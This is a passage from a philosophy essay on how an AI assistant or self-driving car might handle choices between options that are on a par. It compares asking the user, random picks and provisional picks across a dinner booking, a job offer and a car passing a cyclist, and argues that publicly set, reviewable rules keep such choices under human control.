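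Finally, delegating to a machine can make a tragic choice more painful, since programmers may have to write down exactly how much one value counts against another, as with λ for livers. Danaher answers that engineers can build a system whose weighing nobody can see, and that this may sometimes be better. This is a serious drawback for a public service, because patients cannot challenge a trade-off that is hidden from them. A hospital board could instead spare its doctors the choice by publishing a rule before the emergency, with a lottery for patients whose claims the rule cannot separate. The daughter would then know whom to ask about the rule.

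### Three cases

Another policy is to pick provisionally. The system picks an option, tells the people affected that it has done so and that neither option was better, and keeps the other open for as long as it can. If they want the other one, it switches. Yudkowsky's advice to "leave options open" is similar in spirit. The table compares this policy with Wang's three in cases that differ in what is at stake and for whom.

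| | Restaurant booking | Jane's job offer | Car passing a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low | High | Tiny each time, large across a fleet |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until noon on the day | Depends on the contract | Not after a crash |
| Time available | A day | Two hours | Under a second |
| How often? | Weekly | A few times in a life | Many times a day |
| Whose life does it shape? | Jane's and her friends', slightly | Mainly Jane's | Mostly strangers' |
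| Ask the user | A nuisance | Best, if she can answer | Too slow, and the wrong person |
| Pick at random | Good | Takes the choice from her | Unpredictable |
| Let the system resolve it | No benefit | Takes the choice from her | Creates a policy nobody approved |
| Pick provisionally | Best | Best, if she is out of reach and can withdraw | Works for the rule, not for each pass |

Jane asks her assistant to book dinner for four on Friday, and a Thai and an Italian restaurant are on a par. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for a choice this minor. If the assistant asks Jane while she is in a meeting, both restaurants may fill up before she replies. If it books the Thai one at random and tells her she can switch until noon on Friday, she has a table and loses almost nothing. The message also lets her correct the choice if the assistant has missed something, such as a friend's peanut allergy.

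A provisional pick also works better than a commitment by the assistant. Commitments are meant to hold even when the rejected option gets slightly better, but Jane wants the booking to change as soon as she prefers pasta. If the assistant changed its own objectives to favour Thai food, she would have to undo that as well as the booking.

Fifty notices a year could tire her as much as fifty questions. The assistant could put the small ones into a monthly summary that shows how often it sent her to each event. She would then notice if it had booked drinks with the bankers eight times and never the drawing class, and she could tell it to change.

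At ten in the evening, the assistant sees that the bank's job offer to Jane expires at midnight. The art school will hold her place until the end of the month. If Jane is awake, the assistant should ask her, because it is only one question, it affects the rest of her life, and she still has two hours to answer. The assistant can also ask the bank for more time.

Jane may not manage to commit by midnight, and might accept the bank's offer because it feels safe. Chang says in the interview that people usually deal with hard choices this way and that it is a mistake, since neither option is the wrong one. Chang herself drifted into law for the security, but she adds that this put her in a position to commit to philosophy later. Jane can recover from her drift too, especially if the assistant does not record it as a commitment to security.

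Now suppose that Jane is on a plane and out of reach. If the bank's terms let her withdraw within a week without penalty, accepting keeps both careers open, while doing nothing closes off banking. Accepting for now is better than waiting, even though banking is no better than painting. The assistant should tell the bank that Jane has not yet decided, and tell Jane when she lands. If the week is about to end and she has not answered, it should withdraw the acceptance, because silence can confirm a small choice such as a dinner but should not commit her to a career. Choosing painting should also take her no more work than choosing banking, or the provisional choice will become final through inertia.

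If accepting the bank's offer would bind Jane and forfeit her place at the art school, the assistant cannot choose provisionally. Unless she has told it what to do, it should let the offer lapse. She loses a good option either way, but accepting would also put her under an obligation she never agreed to.

A self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road as a motorcyclist approaches. Moving twenty centimetres to the right would make the cyclist safer but the motorcyclist less safe. If slowing down would protect both, the car should slow down. But Wang notes that ordinary driving constantly distributes risk between people, and some of the remaining ways to distribute it may be on a par.

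The danger in each pass is small, but a fleet repeats it. If a position adds a one in ten million chance of hitting the cyclist, and the fleet makes a billion such passes a year, about a hundred more cyclists will be hit each year. None of them chose the car or can undo the collision. There is no time to ask the passenger, and letting the passenger decide would be unfair. A car that chose its position at random on every pass would be hard for other road users to predict. If each car decided for itself, it would be adopting a road safety policy that no one had approved.

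People can still make the choice, but they have to do it before the journey because nobody has time to consult them on the road. A transport authority could hear from cyclists, motorcyclists and drivers, find several ways of sharing the risk that are on a par, and select one for all cars to follow. Chang worried in 2021 that a car that swerves to avoid a fox, at some risk to its passenger, acts on "alien, AI values". If the car follows a rule that people have argued over and adopted, it acts on human values.

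Unlike a car making a manoeuvre, the authority can treat its choice as provisional. It can publish the rule, admit that other rules were no worse, and set a date to review it using the accident figures. A cyclist who thinks the cars pass too close can then object to the rule and ask the authority to change it.
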